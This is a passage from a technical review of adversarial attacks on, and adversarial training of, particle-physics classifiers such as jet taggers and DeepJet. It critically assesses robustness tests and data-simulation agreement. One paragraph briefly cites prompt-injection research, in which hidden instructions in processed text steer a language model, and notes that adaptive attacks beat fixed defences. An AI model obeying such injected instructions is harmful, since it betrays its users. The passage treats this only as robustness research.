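| Missing energy | 0.168 | 6% | 0.076 | 5% |

The quark–gluon selection lost 0.008 ± 0.005 in efficiency and 0.007 ± 0.004 in rejection, about a quarter of its small separation. The missing-energy selection lost about the same share as the network. These losses may be real, although Flek and colleagues regard them as consistent with statistical fluctuations. The 24% share is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, but the nominal and attacked samples contain the same events, as they point out for the top-quark task. Most fluctuations should therefore cancel, and the true uncertainties should be smaller than the printed ones.

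Only the top-quark task clearly supports the claim that cuts are more robust than networks, and the attack there targeted only the network. Physicists would need to test the cuts against an attack aimed at them before calling them more robust. The result does show that a change that harms a network can leave simple cuts almost unaffected, so physicists who run both on real data could treat disagreement between them as a warning sign.

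### How close each event is to a changed decision

The fooling ratio and the AUC describe a whole sample, but MiniFool tests one event at a time. It finds how far its assumed uncertainties must grow before the network's decision changes. Flek and colleagues used it on seven tau-neutrino candidates that IceCube reported in 2024, against an expected background of 0.5 events. They attacked the network that separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, the most important background.

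One of the seven candidates changed class at the nominal uncertainty of 10% per pixel, and also somewhat below it. The other six changed only at about ten times that uncertainty, or roughly 100% of each pixel's signal. IceCube's sensor uncertainties are much smaller than that, so measurement errors of this kind are very unlikely to have caused those six decisions.

In simulation, perturbations no larger than the nominal uncertainty were typically enough to change the class of electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos, while genuine tau neutrinos needed much larger perturbations. The candidate whose class changed easily therefore looks like background. One background event would not be surprising, since 0.5 were expected, which gives a 39% chance of at least one.

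The scan alone cannot show whether the fragile candidate is a tau neutrino or background, because a few genuine tau neutrinos may be fragile too. Suppose 5% of genuine tau neutrinos and all background events are fragile. The seven candidates are expected to include 6.5 genuine events and 0.5 background events, so about 0.3 genuine events and 0.5 background events would be fragile. The fragile candidate would then have about a 60% chance of being background. The true chance depends on how often genuine tau neutrinos are fragile in simulation.

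#### Confident mistakes

Some fragile events have scores far from the threshold. In one simulation, the network misclassified an electron neutrino as a tau neutrino with a score of 0.991. MiniFool lowered the score to 0.141 using only a tenth of the nominal uncertainty. An event with a score close to 1 can therefore still be near the decision boundary in input space.

Flek and colleagues found the same pattern in the CMS flavour tagger DeepJet. They picked 200 jets that DeepJet had labelled as b-jets with at least 87% confidence, half of them correctly and half wrongly. As they increased the uncertainties, the average score of the misclassified jets fell sooner than that of the correctly classified jets, although both groups had started with similar scores. The pattern also held for handwritten digits, where the attack corrected about 80% of the misclassified ones.

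This means that such an attack can have a high success rate partly because it corrects mistakes, and that the scan contains information the score lacks. Flek and colleagues suggest using the scan to remove fragile events, which would make event selections purer. It would also remove some signal, and they do not report how much.

#### DeepJet on a million jets

On a test sample of a million jets, DeepJet had an AUC of 0.932. The attack had almost no effect when the scale factor s was 0.0002. The AUC fell to 0.887 at s = 0.0003 and to 0.752 at s = 1, where the assumed uncertainty is about as large as the inputs.

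The input shifts that cause the first drop are tiny. The function that MiniFool minimises is at most 1 for an unchanged jet, so it is also at most 1 for the best attack. This limits the root-mean-square shift of the inputs to s normalised units. If one normalised unit of jet momentum were 50 GeV, an s of 0.0003 would correspond to 0.015 GeV, far less than the 2 GeV uncertainty on a 100 GeV jet.

However, these values of s are weak evidence about real detectors, because the test did not use measured uncertainties. DeepJet's inputs also include particle counts and yes-or-no flags, for which a tiny shift has no physical meaning, so the attack may rely on values that no detector could produce. Repeating the test with those inputs held fixed, and with measured uncertainties for the rest, would show how much of the drop remains.

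The AUC of 0.752 is also hard to interpret. If MiniFool had reversed every decision, the AUC would have fallen well below 0.5, so many jets must have kept their class even with very large uncertainties. DeepJet may be robust for those jets, or the ten-iteration search may have missed changes that would have reversed their classification.

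## Retraining on a stored set of attacked events

Flek and colleagues tried adversarial training on their three classifiers using a stored set of attacked events. They attacked each dataset once, using the network trained on nominal events, and reused the results. When they trained on nominal and attacked events together, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of event disappeared in all three tasks. However, the attacked test events also targeted the original networks, so the results don't show whether the retrained networks would withstand an attack designed for them.

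### The procedure and the results

Flek and colleagues split the attacked copies into training, validation and test sets the same way as the nominal events, so no test event had a copy in the training set. They trained networks of the same design on the attacked events alone or on the nominal and attacked events together, and tested each network on nominal events and on the stored attacked ones.

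| Task | Training events | AUC, nominal test | AUC, attacked test | Efficiency, nominal test | Efficiency, attacked test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | Nominal | 0.842 ± 0.001 | 0.815 ± 0.001 | 0.600 ± 0.004 | 0.580 ± 0.003 |
| | Attacked | 0.824 ± 0.003 | 0.834 ± 0.008 | 0.580 ± 0.006 | 0.588 ± 0.004 |
| | Both | 0.840 ± 0.001 | 0.846 ± 0.006 | 0.603 ± 0.005 | 0.614 ± 0.004 |
| Quark–gluon | Nominal | 0.704 ± 0.002 | 0.692 ± 0.002 | 0.794 ± 0.002 | 0.781 ± 0.002 |
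| | Attacked | 0.688 ± 0.005 | 0.698 ± 0.007 | 0.779 ± 0.003 | 0.781 ± 0.002 |
| | Both | 0.716 ± 0.004 | 0.714 ± 0.003 | 0.806 ± 0.003 | 0.802 ± 0.002 |
| Missing energy | Nominal | 0.668 ± 0.003 | 0.658 ± 0.003 | 0.490 ± 0.003 | 0.480 ± 0.003 |
| | Attacked | 0.657 ± 0.004 | 0.648 ± 0.003 | 0.479 ± 0.004 | 0.464 ± 0.003 |
| | Both | 0.660 ± 0.003 | 0.666 ± 0.003 | 0.480 ± 0.003 | 0.488 ± 0.003 |

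The ± values are spreads over the repeated trainings. The averages are more precise than these spreads, but by an unknown amount, because the study doesn't give the number of repetitions. Comparisons based on the spreads are therefore rough and probably understate the significance of a difference.

Training on attacked events alone lowered the nominal AUC by 0.018, 0.016 and 0.011. In the quark–gluon and missing-energy tasks, this drop was slightly larger than the one caused by the attack, which was 0.012 and 0.010. In the missing-energy task, the training also lowered the AUC on attacked events, from 0.658 to 0.648. This is surprising because the original network has the same design and did better on the same events. The difference is about 2.4 times the combined spread, so it could be due to chance, or the training may have stopped at a poor solution.

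Training on both kinds of event worked much better, but the results differed by task. The top-quark network kept its nominal accuracy and gained 0.031 on attacked events. The quark–gluon network improved on both. The missing-energy network gained 0.008 on attacked events and lost 0.008 on nominal ones, so its average over the two tests stayed at 0.663. Its efficiencies nearly swapped, from 0.490 and 0.480 to 0.480 and 0.488. Retraining closed the gap but didn't restore the nominal accuracy. If real collisions resemble the nominal events more than the attacked ones, the retrained missing-energy network is probably the worse choice.

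After retraining on the mixture, the remaining AUC gaps were −0.006 ± 0.006, 0.002 ± 0.005 and −0.006 ± 0.004, where a negative value means that the network did better on attacked events. Flek and colleagues describe these gaps as compatible with zero, but they also write that retraining "reduces, but does not entirely eliminate, the observed effects". That statement seems more cautious than the mixture results warrant, though it fits the missing-energy network trained only on attacked events, which still had a gap of 0.010 ± 0.005. It would also fit if "effects" includes the changes of about one percentage point in nominal accuracy.

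### Why attacked events alone are poor training data

Image research has found a far more extreme case of the same problem. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) attacked every training photograph in CIFAR-10 once, using a fixed network, and kept the original labels. A new network trained on the attacked photographs classified only 6% of ordinary test photographs correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on the original photographs reached 95%. One trained on photographs with random noise of the same maximum size still reached 91%, so the damage came from choosing the changes to fool the fixed network.

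Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the attack adding patterns that the original network associates with another class. A photograph of a dog may gain faint patterns typical of cats while keeping the label "dog", so the new network learns to associate those patterns with dogs. The new network classified nearly 100% of the attacked training photographs correctly, but only about 6% of the original versions. When they replaced the labels with the wrong classes that the original network had assigned, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose to 76%.

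The collider attacks shift events much less relative to the differences between classes, which probably explains why AUC fell by only 0.01 or 0.02. A classifier with a single input might lose nothing. If an attack slightly lowers the jet momenta of signal events and slightly raises those of background events, higher momenta still indicate signal. With several inputs, the attack makes the inputs that the original network used most less informative, so a network trained only on attacked events relies on them less than it should for nominal events.

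The labels are another problem. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, argues that an attack can change an example's class probabilities while the attacked copy keeps the original label, which the paper calls implicit label noise. In the earlier logistic example, the attack lowered a signal event's score from 0.525 to 0.465. If these scores were true probabilities, 46.5% of events with the new inputs would be signal, but every copy made from a signal event is labeled "signal".

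Adding unattacked examples to the training set removes most of the damage. When half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs were unattacked, the network reached 92.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a network trained on the unattacked half alone. The attacked half made almost no difference, much as in the top-quark task.

### What else could explain the recovery

Flek and colleagues don't report several controls that would show how much of the recovery comes from the attack. The mixture has twice as many training events as the nominal sample (160,000 instead of 80,000 in the top-quark task), so each pass through it updates the parameters about twice as many times if the batch size stays the same. The slightly altered copies may also make it harder for the network to memorise individual events. Either effect could raise the AUC without making the network more robust.

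Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, suggest that training on attacked examples acts as a regulariser, discouraging a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. They expect this to help networks that overfit and harm others. The quark–gluon network had 100,000 parameters and only 40,000 nominal training jets, and its nominal AUC rose by 0.012. If attacked jets benefited from the same general improvement, it would account for more than half of the 0.022 gain on those jets. In the top-quark task, the nominal AUC didn't rise, so extra training data alone can hardly explain the 0.031 gain on attacked jets.

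Two more training runs would help separate these effects. One would use each nominal event twice, and the other would pair each nominal event with a copy shifted by the same amounts as in the attack but with random signs. If the randomly shifted copies worked as well as the attacked ones, the direction of the attack's shifts would not matter.

In image research, networks trained on aimed attacks have resisted attack better than control networks trained on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks on handwritten digits caused an error rate of 89.4% in an ordinary network and 17.9% in one trained on attacked digits. Training with two kinds of random noise instead gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also found that training with random noise gave no protection. But the attacks on digits raised the error rate by almost 90 percentage points, while the collider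 attacks lowered the AUC by at most 0.027, so a small general improvement from retraining would matter much more in the collider case.

Replacing the network may also weaken the attack, even if the new network never trains on attacked events. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier from different starting points. Only 41–46% of the images that fooled one copy in a multi-step attack also fooled the other. A new collider network trained only on nominal events might therefore lose less performance on the stored attacked events than the original network does. Flek and colleagues repeated all their trainings, but they don't state whether they made a new attack each time. If they did, each attack was tested before retraining on the network it was made for, but after retraining on a different one.

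### Does the shift reveal the label?

In four of the six retraining results, the AUC was higher on attacked events than on nominal ones, even though an attack is supposed to make events harder to classify. One possible cause is label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues discovered when they trained a network on photographs attacked with the one-step method FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of ordinary photographs correctly and 86–89% of attacked ones.

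The attack uses an event's true label to choose the direction of each shift, so a network that can recognise the direction can infer the label. Suppose a detector measures the same jet momentum twice, and the two values always agree in nominal events. An attack lowers the first value for signal and raises it for background, but leaves the second unchanged. A network trained on these events can classify them perfectly by subtracting one value from the other. In nominal events the difference is always zero, so it cannot help the network classify them.

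The top-quark inputs may contain a weaker version of this clue, because the attack changes the jet momenta but probably not the number of jets above 40 GeV. If an attacked event is listed with two jets above 40 GeV but its second jet has only 39.7 GeV, the attack must have lowered that momentum. Top-quark events tend to have higher-momentum jets, so the attack would usually lower their momenta and raise those of W-boson events, and the mismatch would suggest a top-quark event. Few events lie close enough to 40 GeV for this to matter, but other relations among the inputs could provide similar clues.

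The collider results provide weak evidence for leaking. None of the four AUC differences exceeds 1.5 times its printed uncertainty. Weighting all six differences by their uncertainties gives an average advantage of 0.002 ± 0.002 for attacked events, which is compatible with zero.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that leaking disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their shifts are harder to predict. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack didn't use true labels, but attributes it to training on one-step attacks. The collider attacks took 15 or 20 steps, which makes leaking less likely. However, the steps were small, and if the gradients' signs rarely changed from step to step, the result would be close to that of a single larger step.

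Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that use the network's predicted label instead of the true one. This works less well when the classes overlap heavily. In the earlier bell-curve model, the top-quark network misclassifies about 24% of events, and an attack based on its predictions would push those events toward the correct class. A better test might be to choose a label at random for each test event and apply the attack's shift for that label. The AUC of an ordinary network should then barely change, while a network that uses the shifts to identify labels would do much worse.

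### Stored attacks and new attacks

The most important missing test is a new attack on the retrained networks. Flek and colleagues don't report one, and without it, the published results don't establish that retraining made the networks more robust.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, each of which separates signal from background with an AUC of 0.842. The original network uses only a, and an attack that shifts a lowers its AUC to 0.815. Retraining produces a network that uses only b. The stored attack did not change b, so the AUC on the stored attacked events returns to 0.842. But a new attack could shift b and lower the AUC to 0.815 again, so the retrained network would be just as vulnerable as the original despite its complete recovery on the stored events.

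Fowl and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a network trained with a stored attack only has to fit one fixed attacked copy of each training example, while renewing the attack throughout training forces the network to classify correctly everywhere within the allowed region around each example.

#### What machine-learning researchers found

Early results showed that resistance to one attack may not extend to another. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network to withstand one-step attacks on photographs, and it correctly classified 74% of the photographs attacked this way. Under a multi-step attack of the same maximum size, it classified 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

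A new attack isn't always the harder test, however. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacks that they renewed throughout training. Its error rate was 17.9% under a new attack and 19.6% on attacked digits made for an ordinary network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger difference for a retrained photograph classifier, with 26.6% errors under a new one-step attack and 36.3% on images made for another network. Training had made the network's gradients a poor guide to its weaknesses, an effect called gradient masking, so an attack that followed them missed nearby changes that would have done more harm. If stored attacks do more damage than a new one, the new attack is probably too weak.

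Researchers now expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated and have to be tailored to each defence.

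Recent work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes, supports this position. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks in 24 combinations of attack and defence, and the adaptive version did at least as well in 16. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for one model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

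The problem also affects defences against attacks that reconstruct a network's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that these defences can appear to work because researchers test them with fixed attacks and settings.

Training on attacked examples is still one of the better defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and has a persistent trade-off with accuracy on unattacked data. This assessment is of training that generates new attacked examples at every step, so it isn't evidence for retraining on a stored set.

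#### Does a simulation error need to be adaptive?

As with grey-box attacks, there is a reasonable case for using stored attacks in physics because, like a flaw in the simulation, they aren't fitted to the retrained network.

For a similar reason, Tramèr and colleagues added stored attack images made for several other networks to the training set. The network in training could not weaken those images by distorting its own gradients. They also showed that a network that withstands these attacks makes limited errors on later transferred attacks, provided that the later ones aren't much stronger on average. The result doesn't cover attacks aimed at the trained network itself.

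The three-classifier study used the same procedure to generate its training and test attacks, and both targeted networks trained on nominal events. To test how well a retrained network handles a fixed but unknown simulation error, physicists would need attacked events from independent networks and from other types of attack. They would need a new attack on the retrained network to find its worst performance under the allowed changes.

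### A sound test

A test of retraining could go as follows:

1. Set the allowed changes and the settings of the attack before looking at any test results. Keep each event and all its copies in the same part of the data.
2. Train several networks on each of four samples: nominal events once, nominal events twice, nominal events with randomly shifted copies, and nominal events with attacked copies. Use the same number of parameter updates for the last three.
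3. Test every network on nominal events, on stored attacks made for independent networks, and on a new attack made for that network.
4. Make the new attack as strong as the limits permit. Try several loss functions and random starting points, and add steps until the damage stops growing. For each event, keep the most harmful result.
5. Check for gradient masking by comparing the new attack with the stored ones, and for label leaking by applying shifts for randomly chosen labels.
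6. Report the change in nominal accuracy next to the change under attack, and calculate the uncertainties from differences on the same test events.

The comparisons would then separate the possible explanations:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Original network and a fresh nominal network, both on the stored attack | How much the attack weakens when the network changes |
| Networks trained on nominal events once and twice | The effect of more parameter updates |
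| Networks trained with duplicates and with randomly shifted copies | The effect of random variation |
| Networks trained with randomly shifted and with attacked copies | The effect of aiming the shifts |
| Nominal and retrained networks, each under a new attack | The gain in robustness |

Physicists could use existing tools for much of step 4. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has finished. Three of the attacks use gradients and one doesn't, which helps reveal gradient masking. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness.

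The tool would need changes for collider data. It normally applies one limit to every input, so physicists could express each shift in units of its uncertainty, which makes every limit 3. They would also have to add the penalties for changes to the histograms. Two of the four attacks aim for a chosen wrong class, which is redundant when there is only one.

Computing time is no obstacle for the three classifiers. Attacking the 10,000 top-quark test events with 20 steps takes 200,000 gradient calculations, about as many as two and a half passes through the nominal training set. Repeating the attack from ten random starting points would take about as long as 25 passes.

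### Repeated retraining with CONSERVAttack

Bechtle and colleagues retrained their classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked the training set with randomly chosen settings, added the results to those from earlier rounds, and trained a network on the nominal events and the whole collection. They ran ten rounds on the Higgs task and five on the task with top-quark and W-boson jets. The Higgs task had about 150,000 nominal events, so its final training set could contain up to 1.65 million events.

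The retraining was repeated, but every attack in a run targeted that run's initial network, so the method never searched for weaknesses that retraining had introduced. It is closer to training on a large and varied stored set of attacked events.

The test was mostly grey-box. Bechtle and colleagues trained ten initial Higgs networks from different starting points, attacked the test set with each, and tested the networks in every run on all the attacked events. The average fooling ratio was about 0.70 before retraining. Afterwards, it was about 0.20 across all rounds and about 0.15 across the best round of each run.

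The safer value is 0.20. Bechtle and colleagues mention no separate sample for choosing the best round, so they apparently chose it by its result on the test attacks. The lowest of ten results tends to be low partly by chance. If the rounds were equally good and their fooling ratios varied randomly around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of ten would average about 0.15. Selection alone could therefore explain the improvement from 0.20 to 0.15.

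Even a fall from 0.70 to 0.20 is too large for random variation to explain, so retraining helped against attacks of this type made for similar networks. But the test attack's settings all lay within the training ranges, so the test didn't include an unfamiliar kind of attack. Bechtle and colleagues publish no white-box results for the retrained networks. Since they had found white-box attacks very hard to withstand, a new attack would probably do considerably more damage.

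The retrained networks may also have learned to recognise attacked events, for example from the mismatch between the 13 calculated Higgs inputs and the other 17. Successful attacks put events on the wrong side of the original decision boundary, so a network could do well by choosing the opposite of the class an event resembles whenever its inputs are inconsistent. This would lower the fooling ratio without helping against any simulation error that leaves the inputs consistent. Recalculating the 13 inputs after each attack, in both training and testing, would remove this shortcut.

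The fooling ratio also can't show whether retraining restored accuracy, since a network that labels every event as background has a fooling ratio of zero. Bechtle and colleagues warn that training on attacked events can reduce accuracy on nominal ones, but they don't report the nominal accuracy of these retrained Higgs networks. The risk is greater than in the three-classifier study because CONSERVAttack can move individual events much farther. In the ring example, training on the background events that CONSERVAttack moved into the centre would make a classifier less likely to identify real signal there.

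### Attacked events as extra data

Attacked events may be more useful when training data are scarce. Bechtle and colleagues reduced the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000 and trained a network on it. They attacked the 5,000 events, added the attacked copies to the originals, and trained again from scratch. The AUC on nominal test events rose in all ten runs, by about 0.01 on average. They also report an improvement on the jet task, where they reduced the training set from about 280,000 jets to 70,000.

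This is better evidence of improved nominal accuracy than the retraining tests above, because the gain appeared on ordinary events in every run. But the study had no control with duplicated or randomly shifted events, so the gain may not depend on the attack. The method is also limited in practice because CONSERVAttack becomes unstable when events are scarce, which is when extra training data help most.

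The shuffle attack has given mixed results. In a 2025 study, Flek and colleagues reduced the training sets of six classifiers, two from particle physics and four from other fields, then doubled the reduced sets by adding shuffled events. They compared the results with those from CTGAN and TVAE, two networks that generate synthetic rows of data, and LowProFool, a gradient attack for tabular data.

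In physics, the AUC improved for top-quark and W-boson jets but fell for identifying Higgs bosons that decay invisibly. Outside physics, it improved for predicting deaths in intensive care, for handwritten digits and for recognising human activities from smartphone sensors, but fell for predicting rain in Australia. Almost all the alternatives also made the Higgs and rain classifiers worse.

The successes don't show that an attack is needed. On the jet task, retraining on the shuffled events worked about as well as retraining on events from CTGAN, which doesn't use the classifier. For the digits and the human activities, only some versions of the shuffle attack produced a significant gain, and picking the best version on the test set exaggerates the gain.

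The two classifiers that got worse were by far the smallest, with 210 and 1,421 parameters, while the other four had between 59,000 and 112,000. This fits the explanation that attacked events act as a regulariser, because a very small network has little capacity to memorise its training data and so gains little from regularisation. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would train small and large networks on the same reduced dataset.

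## Attacking the classifier throughout training, and the test on collision data

A network retrained on a fixed set of attacked data may learn to depend on inputs that the attack didn't change. To prevent this, physicists can recompute the attack throughout training so that it always targets the current version of the network. Stein and colleagues trained a jet tagger this way in 2022, and CMS has since used the method for several of its taggers. These networks clearly withstand simulated attacks better than ordinary ones, but there is much less evidence that their outputs on simulated collisions also agree better with those on real collisions.

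### How the training works

Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x′ for any version of an event that the limits allow, y for the true label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training approximates it for one minibatch, a random portion of the training set, at a time:

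1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, using the current parameters.
2. Shift the inputs in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the shifted inputs.
4. Discard the shifted inputs and repeat with the next minibatch and the updated network.

Stein and colleagues attacked the jets with a single FGSM step. They had about 8.3 million training jets in minibatches of 65,536, so they recomputed the attack against an updated network about 126 times in each pass through the data. Their network never trained on an unattacked jet. One FGSM step needs one extra gradient calculation per minibatch, so training takes roughly twice as much computing time as it would without attacks. With a 20-step PGD attack, it would take about 21 times as much.

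Switching from input a to input b, as in the earlier example, doesn't help when the attack is renewed, because once the network relies on b, the attack shifts b in the next minibatch.

A logistic classifier shows what the network learns instead. An FGSM step of size ε lowers h for every signal event by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and raises it by the same amount for every background event. Training on attacked data therefore penalizes every weight. Suppose that an input, measured in standard deviations, averages +m for signal and −m for background. The attack moves these averages to m − ε and −(m − ε). If m is smaller than ε, both averages change sign, and the classifier does best to ignore the input.

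A hundred independent inputs with m = 0.01 would together give an AUC of 0.556. An attack with ε = 0.01 removes that information, so using these inputs doesn't help the classifier under attack. Ignoring them lowers accuracy somewhat if the simulation models those small differences correctly, but protects the classifier if the differences are errors.

### The first adversarially trained jet tagger

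Stein and colleagues used 11.5 million simulated jets and kept a fifth for testing. Their network has five hidden layers of 100 units and about 59,000 parameters, and it estimates the probabilities that a jet is light, charm or bottom. To separate two classes, they divide the probability of one by the sum of both, so the score for bottom against light jets is P(b)/(P(b) + P(light)).

They trained with ε = 0.01 and tested with values up to 0.05. The 25% cap on each input's change applied only to the test attacks, so a training attack could change a small input by more than 25%.

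At ε = 0.05, the ordinary network's AUC for separating bottom from light jets fell from 0.946 to 0.883. At the threshold that accepts 1% of light jets, its b-jet efficiency fell from 73% to 60%. If a real error caused that drop in efficiency, analysts would need a scale factor of 0.82. The ATLAS b-jet factors quoted earlier lie between 0.92 and 0.98, so this attack is considerably harsher than the errors usually found in b-jet efficiencies, although those factors are for a different tagger.

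The ordinary network also became more vulnerable to attack as it trained. Stein and colleagues saved a copy after each pass through the data and made a separate attack for every copy. As the AUC on nominal jets rose, the AUC on attacked jets fell, so the attacks lowered the AUC least for the least trained copies. Nachman and Shimmin had found the same when they stopped training their larger classifier early.

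Adversarial training greatly weakened this trend without noticeably reducing nominal accuracy. On nominal jets, both networks had an AUC of 0.946 for bottom against light jets. For charm against light jets, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.759 and the adversarially trained one 0.757. Under attack, performance on the charm task fell by 21% for the ordinary network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. If these are relative changes in the AUC, the networks lost about 61% and 24% of their AUC above 0.5, respectively.

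Nominal accuracy did not change here, but in the three-classifier study, training only on stored attacked events lowered the nominal AUC by 0.011 to 0.018. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but renewing the attack during training probably helps. The shifts it produces vary as the network changes, and Stein and colleagues suggest that the effects of these shifts average out over training.

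Each network was tested against a new attack, unlike in the published tests of retraining on stored attacks. But every attack was a single FGSM step, the same kind used in training. Kurakin and colleagues' photograph classifier withstood that kind of attack but failed almost completely against a multi-step one. Stein and colleagues left stronger attacks for future work, though they checked for label leaking and found none.

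They also ran three tests that did not use the adversarially trained network's own gradients:

- **Random noise.** The adversarially trained network lost about half as much AUC as the ordinary one.
- **A transferred attack.** When both networks received the jets altered to fool the ordinary one, the adversarially trained network again did better.
- **Common shifts.** Moving all inputs up together, or all down together, also harmed the adversarially trained network less.

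The common shifts are the closest of the three to a real simulation error. Stein and colleagues set them at 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the input, using published comparisons of data and simulation where these existed and reasonable guesses elsewhere. These shifts were nominally one to five times as large as the attack's, but they did less damage because they were not chosen to fool the network. Adversarial training also gave a smaller advantage against them. An attack test therefore probably overstates how much adversarial training helps with ordinary simulation errors.

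### Is the loss surface flat?

Stein and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shape of the loss around each jet. If small changes to the inputs barely change the loss, no small attack can do much harm. For small shifts, FGSM can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so a flat loss surface is nearly the same thing as resistance to a weak attack.

Their first evidence was indirect. They attacked both networks with ε = 0.1 and plotted the impact parameter d0 of each jet's first track, signed so that tracks from b-jets tend to have positive values. The attack on the ordinary network moved light jets mostly towards positive values and b-jets towards negative ones, reversing the physical pattern. The attack on the adversarially trained network moved jets of each kind in both directions about equally.

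A flat surface would produce this pattern, because no direction would be clearly worse than another. But FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the pattern doesn't show how large the gradient is. A surface covered in small, steep ripples could also produce nearly random directions, and such a network would have masked its gradients without becoming robust. The tests with noise and transferred attacks make this second explanation less likely, though a multi-step attack would be a better check.

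In a single-author follow-up in 2023, Stein mapped part of both networks' loss surfaces around one random test jet. Stein varied the jet's transverse momentum and pseudorapidity by up to half a standard deviation each way and calculated the losses on a 500 × 500 grid. The adversarially trained network's surface was flatter, and changing the pseudorapidity alone did not affect its loss. The ordinary network's loss changed with both inputs but was generally lower.

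This is a weak test, since it covers one jet and two of the 184 inputs. These two inputs also carry little information about flavour, because the training weights give all flavours the same distribution of momentum and pseudorapidity. The follow-up proposes measuring flatness in more dimensions and adding a penalty to the training loss for the largest change found near each jet. It also concedes that an attack is an unphysical scenario. The important question for physics is whether a tagger performs as well on real jets as on simulated ones.

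### DeepJet in simulation and in 2017 collisions

CMS tried the method on DeepJet, whose 613 inputs include many measurements of individual particles. In Stein (2022), *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, the attack has ε = 0.01 in both training and testing, scaled to the spread of each input. It changes no input by more than 20% and leaves whole numbers and empty slots alone. The AUCs in simulation were:

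| Classes separated | Ordinary, nominal jets | Ordinary, attacked jets | Adversarial, nominal jets | Adversarial, attacked jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom and light | 0.963 | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| Charm and bottom | 0.897 | 0.722 | 0.884 | 0.817 |
| Charm and light | 0.774 | 0.577 | 0.763 | 0.649 |

Adversarial training removed between 42% and 62% of the drop caused by the attack. It also lowered DeepJet's nominal AUC by 0.003 to 0.013, whereas the simpler tagger had lost almost nothing. The attack damaged DeepJet more than the simpler tagger, even though ε was only a fifth as large. For bottom against light jets, the ordinarily trained DeepJet lost 0.077, compared with 0.063 for the simpler tagger. Stein attributes the greater damage to DeepJet's several hundred additional inputs.

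Both versions of DeepJet then processed collisions that CMS recorded in 2017, with no attack applied. Three selections each enriched the sample in a different kind of jet. Events with two muons from a Z boson supplied mostly light jets. Events with a W boson and a jet containing a muon supplied charm jets, and similar events with additional jets supplied bottom jets. For each selection, Stein compared histograms of three scores in data and simulation before any calibration.

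The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance D used earlier for the shuffle attack and CONSERVAttack. The values below are in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Jets selected | Classes the score separates | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Bottom and light | 3.6 | 0.6 | −82% |
| | Charm and bottom | 3.5 | 0.6 | −84% |
| | Charm and light | 9.5 | 4.7 | −51% |
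| Charm | Bottom and light | 26.3 | 18.9 | −28% |
| | Charm and bottom | 23.5 | 30.7 | +31% |
| | Charm and light | 22.6 | 17.7 | −22% |
| Bottom | Bottom and light | 35.1 | 33.3 | −5% |
| | Charm and bottom | 25.3 | 30.1 | +19% |
| | Charm and light | 48.2 | 29.2 | −39% |

Agreement improved in seven of the nine comparisons, most for light jets. If the histograms are normalised and the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 3.6 means a typical bin differs by about 5% between data and simulation, and 0.6 means about 2%. For bottom jets, the typical difference was 14–20% with ordinary training and 15–16% with adversarial training, so most of the disagreement remained.

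Stein calls the improvement significant but gives no uncertainties. If each comparison had been equally likely to go either way, at least seven of the nine would have improved 9% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because the ratio of a jet's charm and light probabilities equals its charm-to-bottom ratio times its bottom-to-light ratio, so any two of the scores determine the third. The number of improvements is therefore weak evidence. The sixfold falls for light jets are more convincing, though the training would need to be repeated to show how much they vary.

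Both increases involve the score that separates charm from bottom. Stein reports that the adversarially trained network recognised a larger share of charm jets in data than in simulation, and argues that this is a sign of good generalisation. This is better than losing charm jets in data, but analysts would still have to correct for the difference. Stein also describes ε = 0.01 as nearly perfect for light jets and close to over-correcting for charm jets, and suggests a separate attack strength for each flavour. If physicists tuned ε on these comparisons, they would need other data to test the result.

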